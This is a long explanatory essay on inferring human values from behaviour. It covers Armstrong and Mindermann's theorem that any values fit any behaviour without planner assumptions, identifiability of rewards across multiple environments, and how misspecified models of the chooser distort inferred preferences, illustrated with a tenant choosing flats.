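What people learn about the options can also fail to carry over to new choices. Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues studied this in experiments published in 2018 and 2021. Participants learned by trial and error which symbol in each pair paid better. The stakes were large for some pairs and small for others. The researchers then offered the symbols in new combinations.

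Suppose one symbol in the small pair gives 1 point 75% of the time and the other gives it 25% of the time. The large pair has the same odds but gives 10 points. The better small symbol is worth 0.75 points on average, and the worse large symbol is worth 2.5. When offered both, someone who remembers points will choose the large symbol. But if people score each reward against the most its pair can give, the small symbol scores 0.75 and the large one only 0.25, so they will choose the small symbol. Bavard and colleagues found systematic errors of this kind. In the 2021 work, the errors grew when the original learning was easier.

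That last result would mislead an observer. A person who has learned the pairs well picks the better symbol nearly every time, so an observer who fits the Boltzmann-rational model will infer a high β, meaning that the person chooses reliably. When the symbols are recombined, the observer will then treat the person's mistakes as strong evidence of what they value. The observer couldn't have predicted these mistakes from the original choices, because none of those choices compared symbols from different pairs.

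### Longer lives and larger stakes

People may cling to a rule for longer in the laboratory than they would outside it. A correct answer in the drilling task earned ten cents, and people working alone finished both environments in under an hour on average. Someone choosing a home has far more reason to think, and more time to do it. They can also ask for advice, which may help. In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 20 pairs adopted take-the-best after the change, but none of the 20 individuals did.

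Other features of the tasks probably make people look more adaptable than they are. The researchers designed the drilling choices so that the two rules disagreed on half of them, which gave people 78 chances in 156 choices to learn which rule was better. In Şimşek's median yes/no data set, the shortcut and the full sum disagreed on about 4 pairs in 100. At that rate, a person would get about six chances in 156 choices and would need 1,950 choices to get 78.

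Participants also learned after every choice how well they had done. A tenant can judge only the flat they took. If it is tolerable, the rule they used to choose it counts as a success. In Rieskamp's theory, this makes them less likely to abandon the rule, even if a better flat was available.

The share and drilling tasks also had right answers that the experimenters knew. Some evidence suggests that people adjust in similar ways when they choose by taste. Bröder and Newell cite work by Payne, Bettman and Johnson in which time pressure and unequal attribute weights changed how people searched for information before choosing what they preferred. But that work varied the conditions of choice and did not train people in one environment and then reverse which strategies were rewarded. It therefore can't show how long people would keep using a rule about their own preferences after the environment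 changed.

Laboratory studies measure the speed of adaptation by the number of choices people make with prompt feedback, which doesn't convert into months or years. A tenant may have chosen a flat only once in the year after moving, so an observer can't safely say that the tenant's choices by then reflect the new city.

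## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they choose?

An observer who has seen only a few of a tenant's choices can hope that more choices would settle what the tenant wants. Armstrong and Mindermann test that hope by granting the observer everything that behaviour could ever provide. Their observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works. The only task left is to find the right compatible pair, a planner p and a value function R for which

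p(R) = policy

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any value function, some planner turns those values into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever values it is given. This planner returns the tenant's choices whether the tenant's values are 3, 2 and 2 or the tenant wants a dark, noisy flat far from work. So the behaviour doesn't rule out any value function.

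The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some value function makes the planner produce that policy. This is true by definition, because a planner can produce a policy only if some value function makes it do so.

Bayes' rule runs into the same difficulty. If the planner is unknown, the probability that a person with values R would behave this way is a sum over all planners:

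P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | R, p) · P(p)

Here P(p) is the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour. The sum is undefined without P(p), which the observer can't infer from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The Boltzmann-rational model specifies P(p) by putting all the probability on one kind of planner.

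A related result in economics holds even when people make no mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, point out that a person's well-being can depend on the options available as well as the one they choose. In their most extreme example, someone always picks cake over a painful early death, but would be happiest if death were the only option. No choice could reveal this, because anyone who is choosing has more than one option. In a more realistic example, someone is happier with no candy in reach, but never gets rid of it because that would feel like admitting weakness. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even unlimited data on the choices of perfectly rational people can't show which situations make them better off.

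### How much a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). That paper is about machines that receive faulty information about their rewards, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, whatever the machine does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could incur. An unknown planner creates the same problem, because a person's behaviour is then a report of their values that may be distorted in any way.

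The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a machine acts for ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and that under some reward function the best behaviour earns 9 and the worst earns 1. The mirror image gives each step 1 minus its original reward, so behaviour that earned x now earns 10 − x. The best and worst totals are again 9 and 1. The machine's regret is 9 − x under the original and 9 − (10 − x) under the mirror image. These add up to 8, so at least one must be 4 or more, which is half the maximum regret. The machine can't determine from its observations which reward function is correct, because for every fault that fits the original, another fault produces the same observations from the mirror image.

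In the tenant's new city, for example, a system that can't rule out the values −3, −2 and −2 risks a regret of 1 whether it picks the near-only flat or the quiet-and-bright one. It can best limit the worst case by tossing a coin, which gives an expected regret of 0.5 either way.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possible people would leave the same records but want different actions, any procedure that uses only the records picks the wrong action at least half the time for one of them. More records of the same kind don't change this.

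These bounds are less alarming than they sound because they allow for every conceivable distortion. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising for that reason. A conference referee for Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the regret bound added little to the earlier work and advised them to emphasise their simplicity argument more.

### Three absurd explanations

The usual way to choose among unlimited possibilities is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this wouldn't rule out the explanation that a tenant longs for darkness and noise but chooses wrongly every time. They construct three planner-value pairs that are compatible with any policy, and call them degenerate.

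| Planner | Values | What a system acting on the values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the values are | 0 for everything | Treat all flats as equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate value | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate value | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Do anything except what the person would do |

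All three pairs predict the tenant's choices perfectly. In the indifferent pair, the tenant follows a fixed rule and wants nothing. In the greedy pair, the tenant wants to do exactly what they do, so a system acting on those values would copy the shortcut along with its mistake. In the anti-greedy pair, every choice is a mistake. A system acting on the anti-greedy values would choose a flat with none of the three attributes over one with all three, and lose 7 units.

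### Why simplicity doesn't remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior based on this measure roughly halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so an explanation that needs ten more bits than another starts out about 1,000 times less likely.

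The shortest program for any compatible pair can be extended with a few instructions that apply the planner to the values, which gives the policy, and then output "follow this policy and ignore the values" together with a value of 0 for everything. This output is the indifferent pair, so that pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The same is true of the other two pairs, since "1 if the policy would do this, otherwise 0" and "take the highest" are both short instructions. In the tenant's case, the indifferent pair is "goes by nearness, then quiet, then brightness, and wants nothing", which doesn't even need weights.

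The sensible explanation also has an opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the values it receives and then does what p would do:

−p(R) = p(−R)

If the reversed planner −p is given the reversed values −R, the two minus signs cancel and it produces the original policy, p(R). So if a certain planner and a tenant's values of 3, 2 and 2 fit the behaviour, the reversed planner and values of −3, −2 and −2 fit it equally well. The second description only adds two minus signs to the first, so the two are nearly equally complex.

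Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help against the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. It could count against the greedy pair, whose planner seems to need eight runs of the policy to choose among eight flats, one to score each flat. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs to avoid these repeated runs, in which the planner reads the program that computes the values, finds the policy inside it and runs that once.

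Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the values also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But it would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler than this mixture.

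### What is proved and what is conjecture

The results above depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and Occam's razor would then select the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "reasonable" languages, in which building the degenerate pairs from any compatible pair, or reversing a pair's signs, adds at most c to the length. They leave it to intuition how small c has to be. Excluding the specially designed language seems fair, since its designer would already have to know which pair is sensible.

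The size of c is a more serious weakness. If reversing the signs took 20 extra bits, the simplicity prior would make the reversed tenant about a million times less likely than the sensible one, and no behaviour would change that ratio. The referee who doubted the regret bound said that the constant in the draft could be large and asked for an upper limit. The proof shows that the two explanations are close in length, but it can't show which is shorter, and even a small difference in length can make their probabilities very different.

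The proof also doesn't rule out that the sensible pair is the simplest. People might really have values and a planner, and the shortest program for their behaviour might run the planner on the values. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the sensible one and would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, and they give three arguments for this.

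The first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get the size of every such effect right, so it must be complex. But every compatible pair must be complex, because human behaviour is, and the conjecture is about the difference in complexity between pairs.

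The second argument is better. A sensible pair implies a list of mistakes and how serious each one is, and this list may contain information that isn't in the behaviour. In the tenant's case, the true pair implies that exactly one of the 28 choices is a mistake. Identifying it takes about five bits of information, which the tenant's ranking of the flats doesn't provide. People also disagree about such lists. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If reasonable judges can draw up different lists for the same behaviour, the lists must depend on something other than the behaviour.

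Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one. This is weak evidence that simplicity is a poor guide to values, because physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature either, and few people draw the same conclusion about physics.

The second argument makes the conjecture plausible, but a short way of computing people's mistakes from their behaviour could still exist.

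### When the choice of explanation matters

Having several explanations that make identical predictions is usually harmless. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, and an engineer would get the same results with either. Similarly, someone who only wants to forecast a tenant's choices doesn't need to know which combination of planner and values is correct.

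Two explanations can both fit everything a person does, yet lead to different actions when a machine tries to help. A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks a lot of coffee and has never tried heroin. One explanation is that drinking the coffee is a mistake, since the person would rather not need it to wake up. Another is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since after trying it the person would behave like someone who wants it. A machine acting on the first explanation would help the person cut down on coffee, while one acting on the second would supply heroin.

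Economic policy has the same divide. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of the Danish car market in which a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. All pairs that predict the same behaviour under the new taxes also predict the same revenue and emissions, but they can differ completely on whether people would be better off.

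### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is "Nobody wants a flat because it is noisy", which would rule out the reversed tenant.

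A modest normative assumption can help a lot in separating what people want from how they choose, as an example in Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) shows. They assume that how much a person likes money doesn't depend on how a coin lands. After three heads in a row, the person turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails for one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, the person favours heads in the same way. With no earlier flips, they take the bet with the higher total. These choices suggest the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due".

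The observer can now use the mistake to learn the person's tastes. After three heads, the person prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. To someone who expects tails, this is mostly a choice of four oranges over five apples, so the person likes oranges more. An observer who assumed that the person knew the true odds would see only that the person turned down extra fruit.

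Kőszegi and Rabin note that a perfectly rational person who happens to enjoy betting on tails after three heads would make the same choices. They reject that explanation because it is psychologically odd and gives no guidance about new cases. They think the assumptions economists need are often so mild that nobody should worry about them without a specific reason. That seems right for the coin, but there is a specific reason to worry in the tenant's case, because the two explanations that matter, adding with 4, 2 and 1 or going attribute by attribute with 3, 2 and 2, are both ordinary.

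Later formal work has mostly assumed a planner instead of trying to get around the theorem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity about values remains under each of the most common planners, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) does the same for planners that may fit people's impatience better. Both make the normative assumption explicit, which is better than hiding it, but neither shows how to infer it from behaviour.

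### Could other kinds of data help?

Some evidence about what a person wants is internal to that person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards beat almost anything he could hold, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. These values are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

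If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show what she wants. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Watching Alice play other hands would help a human observer, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the observer already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

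Human writing is another source, and it is full of remarks about what people want and where they go wrong. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how well a machine could learn from it. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", are enough to teach the machine roughly what a preference is. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and much less like some other biases. A machine that had learned the wrong categories would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour, and would not learn from it which choices are mistakes.

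Armstrong argues that copying people's inborn ability to understand each other may not avoid the problem, because someone would first have to find that ability within everything else the brain does, and this could be as hard as finding the preferences.

Language models have probably made the optimistic scenario more likely since 2020, because they can usually identify what most people would call a mistake. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the models learned normative assumptions from text in which people had already made those judgements. It is less clear how much this helps with the tenant. Most readers would agree that nobody wants noise for its own sake, but general knowledge of people isn't enough to determine whether this tenant values nearness at 3 or at 4.

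### Rules that fitted an older environment

Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider an assumption close to ecological rationality, that many biases may have been the best use of limited thinking power in the environments where people's ancestors lived. An observer could then look for values and planners that would have made the behaviour optimal there, and use them to decide which explanations to take seriously now.

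They doubt that this helps, for two reasons. It seems extremely difficult in practice, since it requires knowing both the ancestral environments and the costs of thinking. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. A rule that was excellent for leaving descendants could still be poor at getting people what they care about.

The second objection is weaker for rules that people learn in their own lifetimes, because the feedback that shapes those rules depends partly on what the person enjoys. An observer might therefore assume that the tenant's shortcut served the tenant perfectly well in the old city. That assumption rules out the reversed values, under which the shortcut would have led to the worse flat almost every time. But it doesn't distinguish weights of 3, 2 and 2 from weights of 4, 2 and 1, because the shortcut causes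 no loss in the old city under either set of weights.

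## Does watching people in more environments settle the matter?

If the observer doesn't know a person's planner, any values can fit the person's behaviour. Now suppose the observer knows that the person fits the Boltzmann-rational model, with a known β, and counts the later consequences of each action as part of its value. One environment still isn't enough to determine the person's values, but two often are. If the person instead chooses by a shortcut, the second environment can make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

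### What one environment leaves open

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. One is representational unidentifiability, which comes from how we write values down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set is just the first shifted and rescaled. They also include the value function that gives everything the same reward. Someone with those values could do anything, so no behaviour by a chooser who never makes mistakes can rule that function out. Knowing β in the Boltzmann-rational model removes most of this ambiguity, leaving only a constant that can be added to every reward without changing any choice.

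The other source is experimental unidentifiability. Two value functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but lead to the same behaviour in the one the observer watches. Amin and Singh's example is a grid in which someone always takes the shortest path to a square x. The person may care only about x, or may also slightly like a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show whether y matters to the person. If the person heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away, the observer also learns something about how much more x is worth than y.

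Much of this ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds a penalty for arriving somewhere and a matching bonus for leaving. Suppose a commuter multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of waiting, and turning left leads to the bakery. An observer could assume that turning left carries an extra penalty of 9 and that leaving the bakery one step later brings an extra bonus of 10. At the moment of turning, the bonus is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel and the commuter behaves as if neither existed.

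Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can invent such a number for every situation, or state, that a person can be in. All the value functions that fit the behaviour have the form

reward(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average v of the next state)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, γ is the discount factor (0.9 for the commuter), and the observer may choose any number v(s) for each state. In a town with 100 places and four possible actions at each, a value function consists of 400 numbers. The person's choices supply only 300, because the four probabilities at each place have to add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one per place.

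The invented penalties do harm when the commuter moves to a town where turning left leads to a park. A system that still assigns a penalty of 9 to turning left will avoid it, because the bonus at the bakery that used to offset the penalty never comes.

Watching a person also doesn't show how rewarding they would find places they never reach. A commuter who can't get to the seafront will do the same things whether they love it or hate it.

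Amin and Singh measured how much this matters in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single environment had an average error of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most.

### How a second environment helps

If the commuter turns left in the new town whenever that is the shorter way, the charge of 9 can't be real. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the values, up to a constant, if the pair is "value-distinguishing". Roughly, this means that no set of invented charges and refunds cancels out in both places. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how two environments can fail to determine the values. If shaping the true rewards one way in the first environment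 and another way in the second gives the same altered rewards, those altered rewards fit everything the observer has seen.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test a computer can run. Each environment adds one unknown per state, and each state-action pair gives one equation. Two versions of a town with 100 places and four actions therefore give 400 equations in 200 unknowns. The values are fixed up to a constant exactly when 199 of those equations are independent. A grid of this size passed the test when 40% of moves went in a random direction in one version and 20% in the other, and the researchers recovered the true rewards up to a constant.

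Some values can't be inferred no matter how many environments a person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for cases that include a variable the person can't influence, such as the weather. The sun shines just as often whatever someone does, so their actions can't show whether they like it. This is usually harmless, because a system acting for them can't influence the weather either. In a grid with changing winds, rewards learned from four simulated people, each in a different wind pattern, were not the true ones, but they still led to the right behaviour in a wind pattern none of the four had demonstrated. The gap would matter if a system chose which city a person lives in, because that choice would affect the weather they experience.

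These results assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every choice. Real observers see only a limited number of choices, which can lead to serious errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one good and one bad. The person's actions have no effect in the first environment and very little in the second, so their choices are close to random in both. The two environments pass Rolland and colleagues' test, but the exact opposite of the true values also fits the behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, a system that acts on those reversed values loses about 4.8 units, with each step in the good state worth 1.

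So it matters how different the two environments are, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure that difference with an angle. If each environment narrows the possible values down to a line on a sheet of paper, the true values lie where the two lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a small error in the position of one moves the crossing a long way. Their bound on regret is proportional to 1 / sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the lines. At 10 degrees, the bound is about 66 times as large as at 90 degrees. In their simulations, one person faced a north wind and another an east wind, and the learned values transferred better when stronger winds made the two environments more different.

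The bound also gets worse as people choose more consistently, because in the Boltzmann-rational model, mistakes show how much better one option is than another. If β is 1 and someone picks the better of two flats 73% of the time, the observer can work out that the flats differ by 1 unit. If the person always picks it, the observer learns which flat is better but not by how much.

### Choosing which environments to watch

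An observer who can design environments needs surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads. The experimenter offers outcomes in pairs and keeps the winners, as in a knockout tournament. With 64 outcomes, six rounds find the best, and a similar tournament finds the worst. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and a 70% chance of the best one, that outcome is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1). Each round of adjustment halves the remaining uncertainty for all the outcomes at once, so ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of the scale. Amin and Singh acknowledge that such complete control is unrealistic.

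Villin and colleagues let the observer choose only from a fixed set of environments. They aim to minimize the worst-case regret, meaning the largest regret across that set.

The method first observes the person in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of their values. It then picks the environment with the largest information gain, which is the one where good behaviour depends most on the parts of the value function that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In this second phase, the bound on worst-case regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of available environments affects how long the first phase must last, but not this rate.

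In a test with 100 mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase was probably longer than necessary. The method often chose mazes with no reachable goal. The simulated person then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

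In another test, Villin and colleagues trained several methods on a varied set of environments and tried them on 1,000 new ones. Inferring values from a single environment led to a worst-case regret of 0.24, higher than the 0.20 for copying the behaviour seen in a single environment and the 0.13 for the version without the first phase.

All the demonstrators in these tests were simulations built to fit the theory. The theory assumes that the person behaves optimally for their true values, apart from random slips, that the observer knows β, and that the values are a weighted sum of known features. If the person is somewhat mistaken about their own goal, or the observer has β wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to the person's regret, and more demonstrations don't remove it. With a wrong β, the limit on this term grows with the square of the relative error, so being 50% off allows 25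 times as much extra regret as being 10% off. This result still requires a single value function, close to the true one, to explain what the person does in every environment.

### The pair that was missing

The tenant's old market lacked the one pair, near-only against quiet-and-bright, that could distinguish weights of 4, 2 and 1 from the true 3, 2 and 2. The natural remedy is to watch the tenant somewhere that offers this pair, and Villin and colleagues' formula leads to the same choice. If we treat each pair as its own environment, and the observer has seen the other 27 once each and currently estimates 4, 2 and 1 with β at 1, the missing pair has the largest information gain of all 28, about two and a half times that of the next best.

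If the tenant added up values, the observer could learn a lot from this choice. Someone with values of 3, 2 and 2 would usually take the quiet and bright flat, and after a few such choices the observer would rule out values of 4, 2 and 1. But the tenant compares the flats one attribute at a time and takes the near-only flat, which the observer treats as evidence for the wrong values.

An observer who assumes error-free addition can't rule out the true weights after seeing 27 pairs, but can after seeing all 28. An observer with the Boltzmann-rational model never rules them out, but the 28th pair strengthens the evidence against them. The tenant's choices are 2.8 times as probable under weights of 4, 2 and 1 as under the true weights with 27 pairs, and 7.6 times as probable with all 28. If the 28th pair then comes up 30 times in the new city, those 30 choices alone multiply the ratio by about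 ten trillion.

Offering more kinds of flat doesn't solve this. Steep enough weights reproduce a lexicographic rule on any finite list of options, even when the attributes aren't yes/no. Suppose the tenant rates each flat from 0 to 9 on nearness, quiet and brightness, in that order of importance. The three ratings can be written as a three-digit number, so a flat rated 7, 2 and 5 becomes 725. Comparing flats attribute by attribute gives the same answer as comparing these numbers, which are sums of the ratings with weights of 100, 10 and 1. With more attributes or finer ratings, the observer only needs steeper weights.

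One benefit of watching people in more varied environments is that the weights needed to explain their choices can become steep enough to look suspicious. Suppose a tenant compares commutes in whole minutes and looks at rent only to break ties, in a city where monthly rents differ by up to $1,500. For a weighted sum of commute and rent to explain every choice, one minute of commuting has to be worth more than $1,500 a month. Most people would find that absurd and suspect that the tenant is using a shortcut. This suspicion relies on a normative assumption about what people plausibly want, because the choices fit the absurd value perfectly.

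*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) points out that no single value function can represent a lexicographic order over all the possible options if attributes can vary continuously. This doesn't help the observer either, because any record of choices is finite. As the tenant chooses between flats whose commutes differ by less and less, the observer can keep fitting the choices by raising the weight on commuting.

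Changing what actions lead to can mislead the observer in the same way. In the city with the fast tram, the tenant's choices should show whether the tenant wants nearness itself or the short commute, but only if the tenant takes the tram into account. If the tenant picks the nearer flat out of habit, the observer will conclude that nearness matters to the tenant for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues suggest that, instead of watching several people, an observer could follow one person whose environment changes over time, as it does in finance, provided that the person adapts, but many people in Bröder and Schiffer's share market did not adapt.

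Villin and colleagues' result about mistaken experts describes the tenant's case quite well. In every city, the tenant picks the flat that someone adding with weights of 4, 2 and 1 would prefer, so more data lead the observer towards those weights. The system then does about as well as the tenant would, mistake included. (Strictly, their guarantees don't cover someone who never slips. With β fixed, an observer would keep scaling the tenant's weights up, to 8, 4 and 2 and beyond, because larger differences in value make such reliable choices more probable.)

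### When the person changes rules

Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, an observer who watches behaviour in two value-distinguishing environments can either determine the values up to a constant or find that no value function fits the behaviour in both. In the second case, the observer knows that some assumption is wrong.

Suppose the old city sometimes offered the missing pair, and the tenant, always in a hurry there, took the near-only flat. In the new city the tenant has a free month, weighs everything and takes the quiet-and-bright flat. No set of weights fits the choices in both cities, because the old choices require nearness to be worth more than quiet and brightness together, and the new ones require it to be worth less.

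An observer with the Boltzmann-rational model can easily miss this, because the model allows for slips. If the tenant faced the pair ten times in each city and chose consistently within each, the best single set of weights makes the two flats equally good, so the model treats every choice as a coin toss. The probability of the tenant's 20 choices is then about one in a million, whereas separate weights for each city can fit them almost perfectly. The observer has to compare the two fits to notice that the choices weren't random.

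An observer can notice the conflict and still not know what the tenant values. The tenant may have used a shortcut in the old city and added in the new one, or the other way round. The tenant's tastes may have changed, or quiet may be worth more in a noisier city.

If the old city never offered the pair, the same switch from shortcut to addition produces no conflict. The 27 old choices fit many sets of weights, and the new choice of the quiet-and-bright flat rules out 4, 2 and 1 but not 3, 2 and 2. The second environment narrows the possible weights, as the observer hoped, because the tenant now chooses the way the observer assumed all along.

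But a different tenant could leave the same record. This tenant's values are in fact 4, 2 and 1, and in the old city they added them up carefully. In the new city, tired of searching, they just count good points, so they choose the quiet and bright flat, which has two to the other's one. An observer who assumes the tenant always adds would again find no conflict in the choices, and would wrongly conclude that quiet and brightness together matter more to this tenant than nearness.

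## How much harm does a slightly wrong model of the chooser do?

The observer in the last section went wrong by assuming that the tenant adds up values. Every practical method has to assume a planner, and nobody can write down one that matches people exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work that found detectable differences between people's behaviour and data generated from the standard models. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. It would be fairly harmless if a nearly right planner always led to nearly right values. Theorists starting from different assumptions have proved both alarming and reassuring results about this.

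### Which errors the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, describes the problem with two planners. The person's real planner, g, turns their true values R* into behaviour. The observer assumes a planner f and looks for values R that would produce the same behaviour:

f(R) = g(R*)

The assumed planner is robust to the error if every R that solves this equation is close enough to R*. The paper uses two standards for "close enough". The weaker requires R and R* to have the same best behaviour in the environment the observer watches, and the stricter requires them to rank all possible ways of behaving there in the same order. The observer has unlimited data, so no mistake can result from a small sample.

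Skalse and Abate apply this to the optimal planner, the Boltzmann-rational planner and the maximum-causal-entropy planner, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The last two use the same formula for a single choice, but over several steps the maximum-causal-entropy planner also counts future bonuses.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
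|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only scales all the values by the same factor. But overestimating β can still cause the harm described earlier when there are few choices to learn from.

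Meeting the weaker standard doesn't protect against a change of environment, even though the Boltzmann-rational model seems to tolerate errors about the chooser under that standard. Suppose someone choosing among three flats takes the best 60% of the time, the middle one 30% and the worst 10%, however far apart their values are. The true values are 10, 3 and 0. An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 infers values of about 1.8, 1.1 and 0, and so correctly identifies the best flat. In a new city, the only choice is between the middle flat and a coin toss between the other two. The coin toss is worth 5 on average and the middle flat 3, but the inferred values are 0.9 and 1.1, so the system wrongly picks the middle flat.

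The weaker standard is falsely reassuring in the tenant's case too. The observer makes no harmful mistakes about the old market, but the theorem doesn't rule them out once the missing pair appears.

### How a small error can become a large one

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standards with a distance between value functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all behaviour the same way, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and around 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. A small distance guarantees a small regret, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst the person could do in that environment.

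They prove that no limit on the error in predicted behaviour, however small, guarantees a distance below 1. This applies to any planner in which slightly different values lead to slightly different behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational one. The simplest case is a person who barely prefers one flat to another. If the flats differ in value by 0.02 and β is 1, the person picks the better one 50.5% of the time. If the values were swapped, the person would pick that same flat 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the observer's model can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

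That reversal loses only 0.02, so it isn't very worrying. Skalse and Abate agree, but they show that excluding tiny values doesn't restore the guarantee. A value function can contain large numbers that almost entirely cancel out, which also leaves the person nearly indifferent, and those numbers may stop cancelling in another environment.

A wrong discount rate has the same effect. If the observer assumes that the commuter who passes a bakery has a discount factor of 0.9, the observer can add a penalty of 900 for turning left and a bonus of 1,000 for leaving the bakery one step later without changing any prediction, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. But if the commuter's real discount factor is 0.89, the bonus is worth only 890 at the moment of turning. A system that acts on these values at the commuter's real rate will count turning left as 10 units worse than it is. With a penalty and bonus ten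 times as large, the error would be 100 units. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed and real rates differ at all, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This is a problem because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

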